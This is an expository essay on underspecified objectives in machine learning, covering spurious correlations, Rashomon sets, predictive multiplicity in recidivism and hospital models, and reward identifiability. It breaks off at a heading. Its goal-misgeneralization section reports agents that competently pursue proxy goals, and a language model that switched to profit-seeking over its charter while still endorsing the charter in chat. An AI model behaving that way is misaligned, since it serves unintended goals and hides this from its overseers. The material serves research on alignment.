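# Keeping several readings of an underspecified objective and choosing among them later

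## What does it mean to keep several readings of an objective?

Developers specify what they want from a machine learning system indirectly, through labelled examples, rewards or written instructions, and these often fit more than one objective. Suppose someone wants software to tell cows from camels, and in their training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground would both label every photograph correctly. The two rules would give different labels to a cow in the desert, but the collection has no such picture. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this case to motivate a training method that first looks for both rules and then picks one. They note that the correct label for a single picture of a desert cow would be enough to choose between them.

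A developer's objective is *underspecified* when the available data, reward or instruction fits several objectives that would lead to different behaviour in new situations. Each labelling rule, reward function or other objective that fits everything the developer has specified so far is a *reading* of the developer's objective, or a *candidate*. The one the developer has in mind is the *intended reading*. A method that keeps several readings open has a *candidate set*, which may or may not contain the intended reading.

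*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier, milder version of the example, in which most cows are on pasture and most camels are in deserts. Its remedy depends on there being exceptions, because their share can vary. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable guide to the animal, a *spurious* correlation. When the figure is 100% everywhere, there is no such difference to learn from. This harder case is a *complete spurious correlation*: two features agree on every training example, so the labels cannot show which one matters.

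Real systems do misclassify such pictures. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image recogniser a picture of a cow on an Alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among its top five labels. They also trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. It misclassified 19% of images from camera sites in the training set and 41% from new sites in the same region.

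### Why ordinary training returns one reading

A *model* here is a function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow". Training adjusts the numbers to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct labels. The labelled examples used in training are the *source data*. The *target data* are the inputs the model will receive in use, which usually have no labels. A difference in make-up between the source and target data is a *distribution shift*.

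Both cow-and-camel rules have zero loss on the source data, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. Training still produces only one set of weights. The usual check, accuracy on photographs held back from the same collection, doesn't distinguish the rules either, because the cows in those photographs also stand on grass.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much this can leave open in systems of practical size. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with identical code and data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's starting values. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary ImageNet test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated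 versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. For changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the training data had constrained some aspects of behaviour much more than others. A copy's ordinary test score did little to predict its accuracy on the altered images.

The scatter is evidence of underspecification. If the training data had merely been a poor match for the altered images, identically trained copies should have failed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues also saw this pattern in medical systems. They compared ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. The models varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

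The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with no neural network. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average length of an infection in days. The early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with five-day infections gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with ten-day infections. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early counts identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure arrived at different pairs depending on where it started.

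However, retraining with new seeds can understate ambiguity or miss it altogether. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained from different seeds become similar again late in training, while smaller ones never do. This is only limited reassurance about large models, because the study compared the probabilities they assign to each next piece of text, not their behaviour under stress tests, and because fifty runs that agree may all have landed on the same unintended reading.

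This is to be expected, because training tends towards whichever fitting reading is easiest to learn, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Their accuracy did not change when the photographs were shuffled among the images, but it fell to chance when the digits were shuffled, even though a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. Averaging several independently trained networks did not remove the bias, so training again is a poor way to find a second reading. In a related test on synthetic data, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time even though other features were right every time.

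The harder feature may not disappear completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph images and reports that networks attend to the photograph, if one takes their top-ranked components as the most important features. The second reading may then be partly present inside a network even when its answers show no trace of it.

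Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a learner moves from a simple rule to a complicated one. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a rule p after N examples is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A simple but slightly unreliable rule wins while N is small. The complicated and more accurate rule takes over once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. On a benchmark of coloured digits, networks changed features along the path this predicts.

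In the cow example, both rules predict every label in the collection, so D is zero for both and the formula selects the rule that is easier to learn, whatever the value of N. If the background is easier to learn than the animal, adding a million more photographs of the same kind will not change the result.

### When the system acts: goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, the system learns by acting. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Here too, a second goal R′ can lead to the same behaviour as the intended goal R throughout training but to different behaviour elsewhere. R′ is then called a *proxy goal*.

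Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this exact. Let V(π, θ; R) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that policy π can expect in situation θ when R does the scoring. They call θ a level, as in a video game. The *regret* of π is its shortfall from the best that any policy could achieve there:

max over π* of V(π*, θ; R) − V(π, θ; R)

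A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R. Training on such a level can never discourage pursuit of the proxy. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for R′ has a regret under R above a chosen threshold. The danger arises when almost all training levels are non-distinguishing but most deployment levels are distinguishing. This shift can lead to *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy whose behaviour fits both R and R′ in training still acts capably after the shift, but in a way that fits only R′.

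The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. They tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It ran and jumped as well as before, but it generally passed the coin and went on to the end of the level.

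"Reach the wall" was another possible proxy besides "move right". When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, so its actions fitted "move right" better. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. One training run had produced two different proxies, neither of which was the coin, so a set of exactly two candidates can easily be too small.

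Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result, so even a small share of levels that separate the readings can have a large effect.

Goal misgeneralization can look similar to a plain loss of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent, which was a loss of capability. Only its behaviour with a partner that took the wrong order counts as goal misgeneralization, because the agent still followed competently and kept incurring penalties. The paper's definition also requires that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting after a little further tuning. It does not require any inner representation of a goal, or a desire to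 pursue one.

The other similar problem is a wrongly written reward. If the CoinRun designers had rewarded the agent for touching the wall, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned full reward, and the designers would have needed to correct the reward. In the actual experiment, the reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it. The two problems are harder to tell apart when a designer writes a proxy reward that works in training and fails later. The distinction still matters in practice, because rewriting the reward doesn't help when it is already correct and the training levels never distinguish the intended goal from another one.

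*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to language models. A model was trained on 8,192 examples of choosing which ship to send on a trading run, in which following a charter of rules and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two motives conflicted in later tests, the model's choice depended on what it had read before this training. It followed the charter in 90% of these cases after reading a large body of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and took the profitable option in 92% after reading about profit-seeking dispatchers.

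Replacing 164 of the examples, again 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut those figures to 13% and 46%. A few wrong examples were enough to overturn the intended goal, much as a few informative ones were enough to rescue it in CoinRun. The setting is artificial, but it shows how easily a reading can change when most of the data don't bear on it. The change was also hard to detect in conversation, because the charter-trained model that had switched to profit endorsed the charter in chat about as often as the one that still followed it.

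### Where ambiguity enters, and four steps for handling it

Instructions can be ambiguous too, like the labels in the cow example and the rewards in the coin example. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines a programming task that asks for the maximum value in a list of integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of three coding models tested, repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's hidden tests required the largest integer. The repeated answers gave no sign that the task could be read another way.

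Such consistent wrong answers affected about 3% of tasks in one common benchmark, 11% in another and 32% in a third. Some of these may be ordinary errors, since all three benchmarks are generally considered well specified. But when the tasks in the second benchmark were deliberately vague, the rate could exceed 50%, which is hard to explain unless ambiguity played a part. So answers can agree because they share a bias, whether they come from asking one model the same question many times or from retraining one network many times.

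Handling several readings deliberately takes four steps.

1. Find candidates. Since repetition tends to return the same reading, a method needs some pressure towards difference, for instance a training loss that penalises several models for agreeing on the target data while all of them fit the source data. This is *diversification*.
2. Keep them. The system carries the candidate set forward in place of a single winner, at some cost in computation, and with the risk that the set is padded with readings nobody would want.
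3. Act meanwhile. A cow on grass needs no decision, because both rules give the same label. For a cow on sand the system can ask, decline to answer, or take an action that would be tolerable under either reading.
4. Choose. New information, such as the label of a desert cow, rules candidates out. This is *disambiguation*.

The final choice depends heavily on which rules the search found. If it found only a rule based on the ground and one based on the colour of the sky, the desert cow's label may eliminate both or favour one by accident. The label cannot be used to select a rule about animals that the search never found.

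## How many different models fit the same data?

By 2001 statisticians had noticed that more than one model usually fits a dataset about equally well. Suppose a researcher has 30 measurements for each subject and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Breiman (2001) pointed out that many of these equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error, and that they lead to different conclusions about which measurements matter. In Breiman's three example equations, only one measurement appears in more than one equation. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

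Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which four people give a court different accounts of one incident. Later researchers turned the effect into a set with a definite boundary. Let H be a class of models, such as all small decision trees. Let L(h) be the share of cases that model h gets wrong, and let h* be the best model in the class. The *Rashomon set* with tolerance ε contains every h in H for which

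L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

With ε at 0.01, a model belongs to the set if its error rate is at most one percentage point above the best.

A Rashomon set is looser than a candidate set because it also includes models that perform almost as well as the best, and many of its members may differ only trivially. Its contents depend on the developer's choice of H, ε and performance measure. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that the amount of conflict varied considerably with the measure, for instance between the set of models with near-optimal loss and the set of models that were nearly the best at ranking cases by risk.

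### Two measures of conflict

A million models could in principle give everyone the same answer, so the size of the set is a poor guide to its consequences. *Predictive multiplicity*, in which models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person, matters more to the people concerned. In 2020 Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of it. Both start from a baseline, the model that the developer would otherwise have used.

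- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases that at least one competing model would decide differently from the baseline.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases that change when a single competing model replaces the baseline.

A small example shows the difference. Three models predict whether each of ten people will reoffend. Model A is the baseline, and the tolerance is ten percentage points.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
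|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | |
| Model A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | 8 |
| Model B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | 8 |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | 7 |

Model B differs from A on persons 5 and 7, and model C differs from A on persons 4, 5 and 8. Four of the ten people could therefore have had a different prediction, so ambiguity is 40%. Replacing A with C changes three predictions, the most of any single replacement, so discrepancy is 30%. If the tolerance shrinks to five points, C no longer qualifies and both measures fall to 20%. Neither measure counts person 6, because all three models make the same wrong prediction for that person.

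Marx, Calmon and Ustun applied the measures to records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published the records, which have become a standard test set. One linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best reversed more than 17% of the best one's predictions. For 44% of the people, at least one linear classifier within that 1% margin gave a different prediction from the best one. The 17% figure matters to a developer who is thinking of swapping one model for another, and the 44% figure to a defendant who wants to know whether a similarly accurate model would have decided otherwise.

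Ambiguity and discrepancy need not rise and fall together. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* extends both measures to models that output a risk, and counts a conflict when the risk estimate changes by at least 20 percentage points. With a tolerance of 1%, discrepancy was 5.4% on data about rearrest, 3.6% on mammography data and 1.2% on data about sleep apnoea, but ambiguity was highest on the apnoea data. Many patients in that dataset could receive a very different estimate from some model, but no single model changed the estimates of many patients at once.

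### Building the set, and what each method misses

For a few simple kinds of model, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. An algorithm called TreeFARMS does this for small decision trees, and it finds more than two million on a simplified version of the COMPAS data. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) compared that list with 500 trees trained in ordinary ways, with varied settings and training data. Ambiguity was 52% for the full list and 48% for the 500 trees. A modest collection can therefore reveal most of the contested cases, at least for trees. But even the full list covers only one class of model, and it excludes neural networks and trees above the permitted size.

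For larger models, developers have to sample from the models that fit the data. The easiest way is to retrain with new random seeds and settings, but this can miss many of the models that fit, as Fehlauer and colleagues' near-identical language models suggest. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they knew the right answer. Half of the points lay in a region where the labels were random, so a representative set of models should have split evenly there. They trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points, varying only seeds and settings, and the trees behaved similarly even in the random region. Varying the data helped more than adding models, as another 200 trees, each trained on 800 points drawn at random from the same 8,000, came much closer to the true level of conflict.

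Resampling is also limited, because it can only reuse examples already in the data. If all the photographs of cows show them on grass, resampling can't produce one of a cow on sand.

A fourth method searches directly for conflicting predictions by adjusting a trained network's weights to raise its score for one case until the network's loss exceeds the tolerance. This shows how far that prediction can move while the network still fits the data. Unlike diversification, none of these methods deliberately trains models to disagree.

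*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares four sampling methods on hospital data. In its simulations, a hospital chooses among 1,000 patients for a care programme, and a patient qualifies by having at least a set number of chronic illnesses in the coming year. Every sampled model had a validation loss within 0.01 of the best for its method. The figures below are for a programme with 250 places and a threshold that 32% of patients meet.

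| Sampling method | Models found | Distinct selections of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Different subsets of features | 1,674 | 502 |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 997 |
| Shuffled data order | 959 | 75 |
| Adjusted weights | 999 | 54 |

Almost a thousand models from the weight-adjusting method produced only 54 different lists of patients. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients appeared on no list. Two lists from the same method typically agreed on about 95% of patients, whereas two lists drawn from all possible lists with the same number of qualified patients would agree on about 75%. The second figure relies on hindsight, since nobody knows at the time who will fall ill, so part of the gap reflects information missing from the records. Missing information does not explain the variation between the four methods. A developer who used only one of them would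 get a poor idea of how many acceptable decisions there were.

Sampling can prove that a case is contested by finding models that give different answers. If all the sampled models give the same answer, the case may be clear or the sample may be too narrow, as Frohnapfel and colleagues note.

### A prison system in which most models agree

Equally accurate models do not always conflict as badly as the COMPAS figures suggest. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less conflict in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about each person. They then searched for simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for each fact and compare the total with a threshold. They found 78 models whose training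 error was within one percentage point of the best in their run. These models gave very different weights to the same facts.

Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time on 1,881 people released in 2019, but all 78 models agreed for just under 70% of those people. The ambiguity was therefore about 30%, so for three people in ten the prediction could depend on which of the 78 models the prison happened to adopt.

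Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest possible agreement between models of a given accuracy. In the table of ten people, the three models make seven errors between them, and two models picked at random agree on 73% of cases. If the seven errors had fallen on seven different people, agreement would have been only 53%. It is higher because all three models are wrong about person 6. The Catalan models also agreed far more than the minimum, because their errors largely overlapped. So part of the agreement consists of shared mistakes, which ambiguity and discrepancy don't measure.

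The reassuring result may not hold for other systems. Singh and Castillo accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score and error rates were similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They suggest that these requirements may have removed models that would have disagreed more. They also did not check, for each person, whether an acceptable model outside the 78 would reverse the prediction. Still, many different models can fit the same data without producing equally many different decisions.

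### Noise, and disagreement about the label

In the artificial data of Frohnapfel and colleagues, no rule predicts the labels in the random region, so conflict there is pure noise and nobody could settle it by explaining what they wanted. Much of the conflict in Catalonia looks similar, because it was concentrated among people whose scores were close to the threshold, where a difference of a few points can change the prediction.

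Other conflicts concern what the label means. Because courts are slow, a person may leave prison and later return for a crime committed before the first sentence. The Catalan rules do not count this as reoffending. Some other tools, including COMPAS, count a new arrest as reoffending even if no conviction follows. Someone who wants to predict arrests needs different software from someone who wants to predict new crimes that end in prison, and collecting more records of either kind will not settle which to build. A similar choice arises in the hospital data, where a programme for high-risk patients could look for those who will cost the most or those who will be the most ill. Jain and colleagues chose illness because earlier research on the same data had shown that selecting by predicted cost can disadvantage Black patients.

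Only this second sort of conflict raises a question about intent, and the measures do not distinguish it from other conflicts. Frohnapfel and colleagues, for example, define the *conflict ratio* as the share of models that give the less common answer for a case. If half the models judge by the animal and half by the ground, a cow on sand has a conflict ratio of 0.5, the highest possible value. A case whose label is random, with both labels equally likely, also has a ratio of 0.5. A person could resolve the conflict over the cow in a second by saying that the software is meant to recognise animals, but has no such question to answer about the random label.

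The measures can also miss a question about intent altogether. Ambiguity is the share of cases in a dataset on which models conflict. The two rules never conflict on the original cow-and-camel photographs, so their ambiguity there is zero, even though they are very different readings. The measures also miss the choice between arrest and return to prison. A developer normally settles on one label first and then builds a Rashomon set around it, so the set contains no models trained to predict the other.

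Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) make a related distinction in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, their review of 80 papers. They argue that where the world itself is noisy, an ordinary uncertainty estimate is enough and comparing many good models adds little. The comparison is more useful when the data support several interpretations. This is guidance on choosing a method, so a developer looking at one contested case still has to work out whether it reflects noise or several possible interpretations. The models' confidence is an imperfect clue. Each model tends to have low confidence near a noisy boundary, whereas a model that classifies animals by the ground they stand on may label the cow on sand a camel with high confidence. However, networks can also give confident predictions on noisy cases.

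Ganesh and colleagues also distinguish between design choices that developers make deliberately, those they make by convention, and those they make arbitrarily. The random seed is an arbitrary choice that varies when developers retrain a model. A convention that every developer follows stays the same in every run, so its effects never appear as conflict between models. If the choice of label is such a convention, a larger Rashomon set will not expose it.

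### Reporting, abstaining and randomising

The least destructive response is to report the conflict between models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy overall and, in some circumstances, for specific persons. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that providers keep a small set of alternative models and give the organisations using the system a conflict ratio for each person. Those organisations would then involve a human in cases with high conflict ratios, a step that Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge goes beyond what the Act requires.

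A system can also abstain automatically. The method in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) sends a case to an expert when its consistency score is too low. The score combines how decisively a group of models favours one answer with how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly. In tests with language models, using several models instead of one substantially reduced the number of errors that escaped review, but moderately increased referrals. The method misses errors when the models agree on a wrong answer, which is a serious problem if a spurious correlation is complete. If every model judges by the ground, for example, they can all mislabel a cow on sand, and the case won't be sent to an expert.

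Randomising is an option when there are more deserving people than places. Jain and colleagues tried giving three-quarters of the hospital places to the patients with the highest scores and drawing lots for the rest among the next in line. With 250 places and 32% of patients qualified, 86.9% of those selected were qualified, against 87.3% to 87.7% for the four sampling methods. The lottery spread the chances more widely and still selected almost as many qualified patients. Whether a lottery is acceptable depends on the setting. Ganesh and colleagues observe that a job applicant can try another employer, while a defendant usually gets one decision.

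Singh and Castillo prefer a fixed rule that gives each prisoner the lowest risk score assigned by any of the 78 models. They justify it by the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The rule was 71.2% accurate on the 2019 releases, against 64.6% for scoring systems trained in the usual way. It wrongly labelled 27.8% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, down from 43.0%, but it missed 31.1% of reoffenders, up from 17.0%. Some of the gain in accuracy probably arose because more than half of the people in the training set had reoffended, against 29% in the test set, so any rule that lowered the scores had an advantage on the test set. The case for the rule rests mainly on a judgement about which mistake is worse. The researchers drew on the law to make that judgement, because it could not be derived from the prison records.

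### Reconciling the models

The most ambitious response is to edit the models until they agree. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) start with 25 good models that each output a probability, and a *validation set* of labelled cases that the models did not train on. Their main procedure is called pairwise reconciliation.

1. Find the two models whose predictions on the validation set differ the most on average.
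2. Collect the cases on which the first model's prediction is clearly higher, and separately those on which the second's is. Keep the larger group.
3. Compare both models with the recorded outcomes in that group. The one with the larger average squared error is the *falsified* model.
4. Shift all of the falsified model's predictions in the group by one amount, partly towards the recorded outcomes and partly towards the average of the original 25 models. Accept the shift only if it reduces the error by a set minimum.
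5. Apply the same shift to new cases on which the same two models disagree in the same direction.
6. Repeat with the next pair, until the remaining differences are small or no further shift passes the test.

For the shift in step 4 there is a formula. If y is the average outcome in the group, c the average prediction of the original 25 models and f the average prediction of the falsified model, the shift is

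λ(y − f) + (1 − λ)(c − f)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the outcomes count relative to the consensus. Suppose one model gives everyone in a group a 70% risk of reoffending and another gives them 40%. In fact 45% reoffended, and the 25 models averaged 55%. The first model is further off. With λ at one half, its shift is half of −25 points plus half of −15 points, or −20 points, which brings its estimate down to 50%.

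On the COMPAS data, this reconciliation procedure cut the rate of disagreement between models by 99.77%. Haghighat and colleagues count two models as disagreeing about a person when their probabilities differ by more than 0.05. Accuracy fell by 0.73% relative to a simple average of the models. The typical gap between a prediction and the outcomes of the 30 most similar people shrank by only 2.11%, so the predictions matched reality hardly any better than before. Haghighat and colleagues recognise that reconciliation does not correct a bias that the models share, and they add a second procedure that nudges each model's predictions towards the outcomes of similar cases.

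Reconciliation is based on the premise that when two models disagree substantially about a group of people, at least one of them must be wrong about that group. This is true if both models are estimating the same quantity, and the recorded outcomes are then a fair way to judge between them. It need not be true if the models have in effect learned different readings of the objective.

Suppose a hospital trains its models to predict cost but wants to find the sickest patients. One model relies mostly on past bills and another mostly on diagnoses. They agree about most people but disagree about patients who are seriously ill and seldom see a doctor. Someone should ask the hospital what it wants the models to identify in these cases. Reconciliation instead checks the models against recorded costs. These patients cost little, so the diagnosis-based model is falsified and the procedure lowers its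 predictions. Afterwards both models give these patients a low priority, the conflict ratio is close to zero, and a system that refers contested cases to a human will not refer them.

An optional first step in the method carries a similar risk. Haghighat and colleagues treat a training example as an outlier when the models, on average, confidently predict the opposite of its label, and they flip the label. This makes sense if the label was a clerical error. But if the training data had a few cows on sand, and most of the models told cows from camels by the ground they stood on, the step would relabel those cows as camels. It would remove the few examples that could have shown which reading was intended, like the 2% of CoinRun levels with the coin in a random place.

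A developer can avoid most of this loss by saving the original predictions before reconciling anything. The 25 models already exist, so keeping a list of the cases on which they disagreed takes almost no extra work. Someone who knows what the software is for can then review the list before the edited models are used.

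## Can feedback single out one reward function?

A developer who finds a reward function too hard to write can try to infer it from what people do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a record of someone's behaviour, such as an expert driver's, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Another approach is to show people pairs of outcomes and ask which is better. Chatbot developers rely heavily on such comparisons in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where they fit a reward function to the answers and then train the chatbot to score well on it.

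To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that links answers to rewards. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If u(a) is the total reward of outcome a, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between u(a) and u(b). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts u until these probabilities match the answers as closely as possible.

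### Different rewards, same behaviour

Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. This *positive scaling* is harmless when a system pursues one reward function, but it matters when a system weighs two candidate reward functions against each other, because doubling one doubles its influence.

*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. Let Φ assign a number, called a potential, to each state the system can be in, with 0 for states where the task ends. An action a that leads from state s to state s′ then earns

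R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and can either go straight to a patient or stop at a pharmacy first and bring medicine. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 at the pharmacy and 0 at the other two places.

| Move | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
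| Depot to pharmacy | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Pharmacy to patient | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Depot to patient | 5 | 0 | 5 |

R rewards delivering the medicine, and R′ rewards collecting it. Under both, the route through the pharmacy is worth 9 (0 + 0.9 × 10 under R, 9 + 0.9 × 0 under R′) and the direct route is worth 5. Nobody could therefore tell from the robot's choice of route which reward function it had.

R′ does not encourage the robot to stay at the pharmacy after collecting the medicine, because the formula also applies to waiting there. If waiting earns 0 under R, it earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step under R′, and waiting forever exactly cancels the 9 points. But a developer who knew only the three rewards in the table and guessed that waiting earned 0 under R′ would give the robot no reason to finish the delivery.

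In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much of this ambiguity remains when a developer has unlimited data. They treat a difference between two rewards as harmless if it cannot change the result the developer needs the reward for. The table gives their main findings for an environment that stays the same.

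| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour with a known pattern of mistakes | Potential shaping, and shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that are out of reach |
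| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of episodes | Scaling, in some environments other changes that preserve order, and rewards for impossible steps |

The robot's two rewards show why it helps to ask about parts of an episode. A person who compares whole routes is judging 9 against 5 under either reward. If they instead compare the step to the pharmacy with the step from the pharmacy to the patient, they are judging 0 against 10 under R and 9 against 0 under R′, so their preference depends on the reward.

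Noisy answers are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, people waver more when two outcomes are close in value, so the frequency of each answer indicates the size of the gap. Perfectly consistent answers give only an order. Someone who ranks three outcomes may value them at 10, 4 and 0, or at 5, 4 and 0. An even chance of the best or worst outcome is better than getting the middle one for certain under the first set of values, but worse under the second. Noiseless comparisons can therefore be too weak to determine the best policy, whereas Skalse and colleagues found the other kinds of evidence in the table sufficient as long as the environment doesn't change.

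### When the environment changes

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so it stays harmless if the robot moves to a new city. But the discount has to stay the same. If γ were 0.4, the route through the pharmacy would be worth 4 under R, less than the direct route, but still 9 under the R′ in the table.

Shifting reward between the results of an action is more dangerous. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that leads to the patient half the time and into a ditch otherwise. One reward function gives 10 for reaching the patient and 0 for the ditch, and another gives the reverse. The shortcut averages 5 under both, so with either function the robot prefers it to a safe road worth 4. Workers then repair the shortcut so that it leads to the patient nine times out of ten. It now averages 9 under the first function and 1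 under the second, so a robot with the second function takes the safe road even though the shortcut usually reaches the patient.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for any evidence that cannot detect such shifts, including unlimited demonstrations in one environment. If an action's possible results or their probabilities change in a new environment, then for any average value we choose, some reward function that fits the evidence gives the action that value. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, and the problem disappears if they depend only on the current state and the action. Collecting demonstrations in several environments also helps, as does combining kinds of evidence that leave different aspects of the reward function undetermined.

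### When the person may be irrational

These results assume that the developer knows how people turn their goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what the person wants and p, the *planner*, is the process that turns wants into actions, including any biases. Many pairs produce the same actions. For someone who drinks coffee every morning, these pairs include the following.

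- The person likes coffee and acts sensibly, which is the pair (p, R).
- The person dislikes coffee and reliably acts against their own wishes. This is the pair (−p, −R), in which the planner minimises what it would otherwise have maximised.
- The person wants nothing and drinks coffee automatically.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing.

An assistant would serve coffee under the first explanation and withhold it under the second. Under the third it would have no goal, and under the fourth it would copy the person, including their mistakes. More observation cannot show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all four explanations still fit. Any reward function fits if it is paired with a suitable planner.

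Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since a pair determines the person's behaviour, it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The automatic coffee drinker comes close to that minimum, because the program needs only the behaviour and a reward of zero, and so does the person who wants whatever they do. A realistic pair also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which takes extra information. Adding two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), so a preference for simplicity also cannot reliably separate a person's wishes from their opposite.

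Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic explanations are more complicated, and they present this as a conjecture. It rests partly on how much judgements of rationality vary between people and cultures. The minus-sign argument is more secure, but it also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language that gives the right pair a very short name.

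Their poker example shows the same problem in a more ordinary setting. Alice holds a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She stays in, which fits two possible rewards that are exact opposites in this decision. She may want Bob's money and have calculated that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning hand.

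### Do assumptions about people help?

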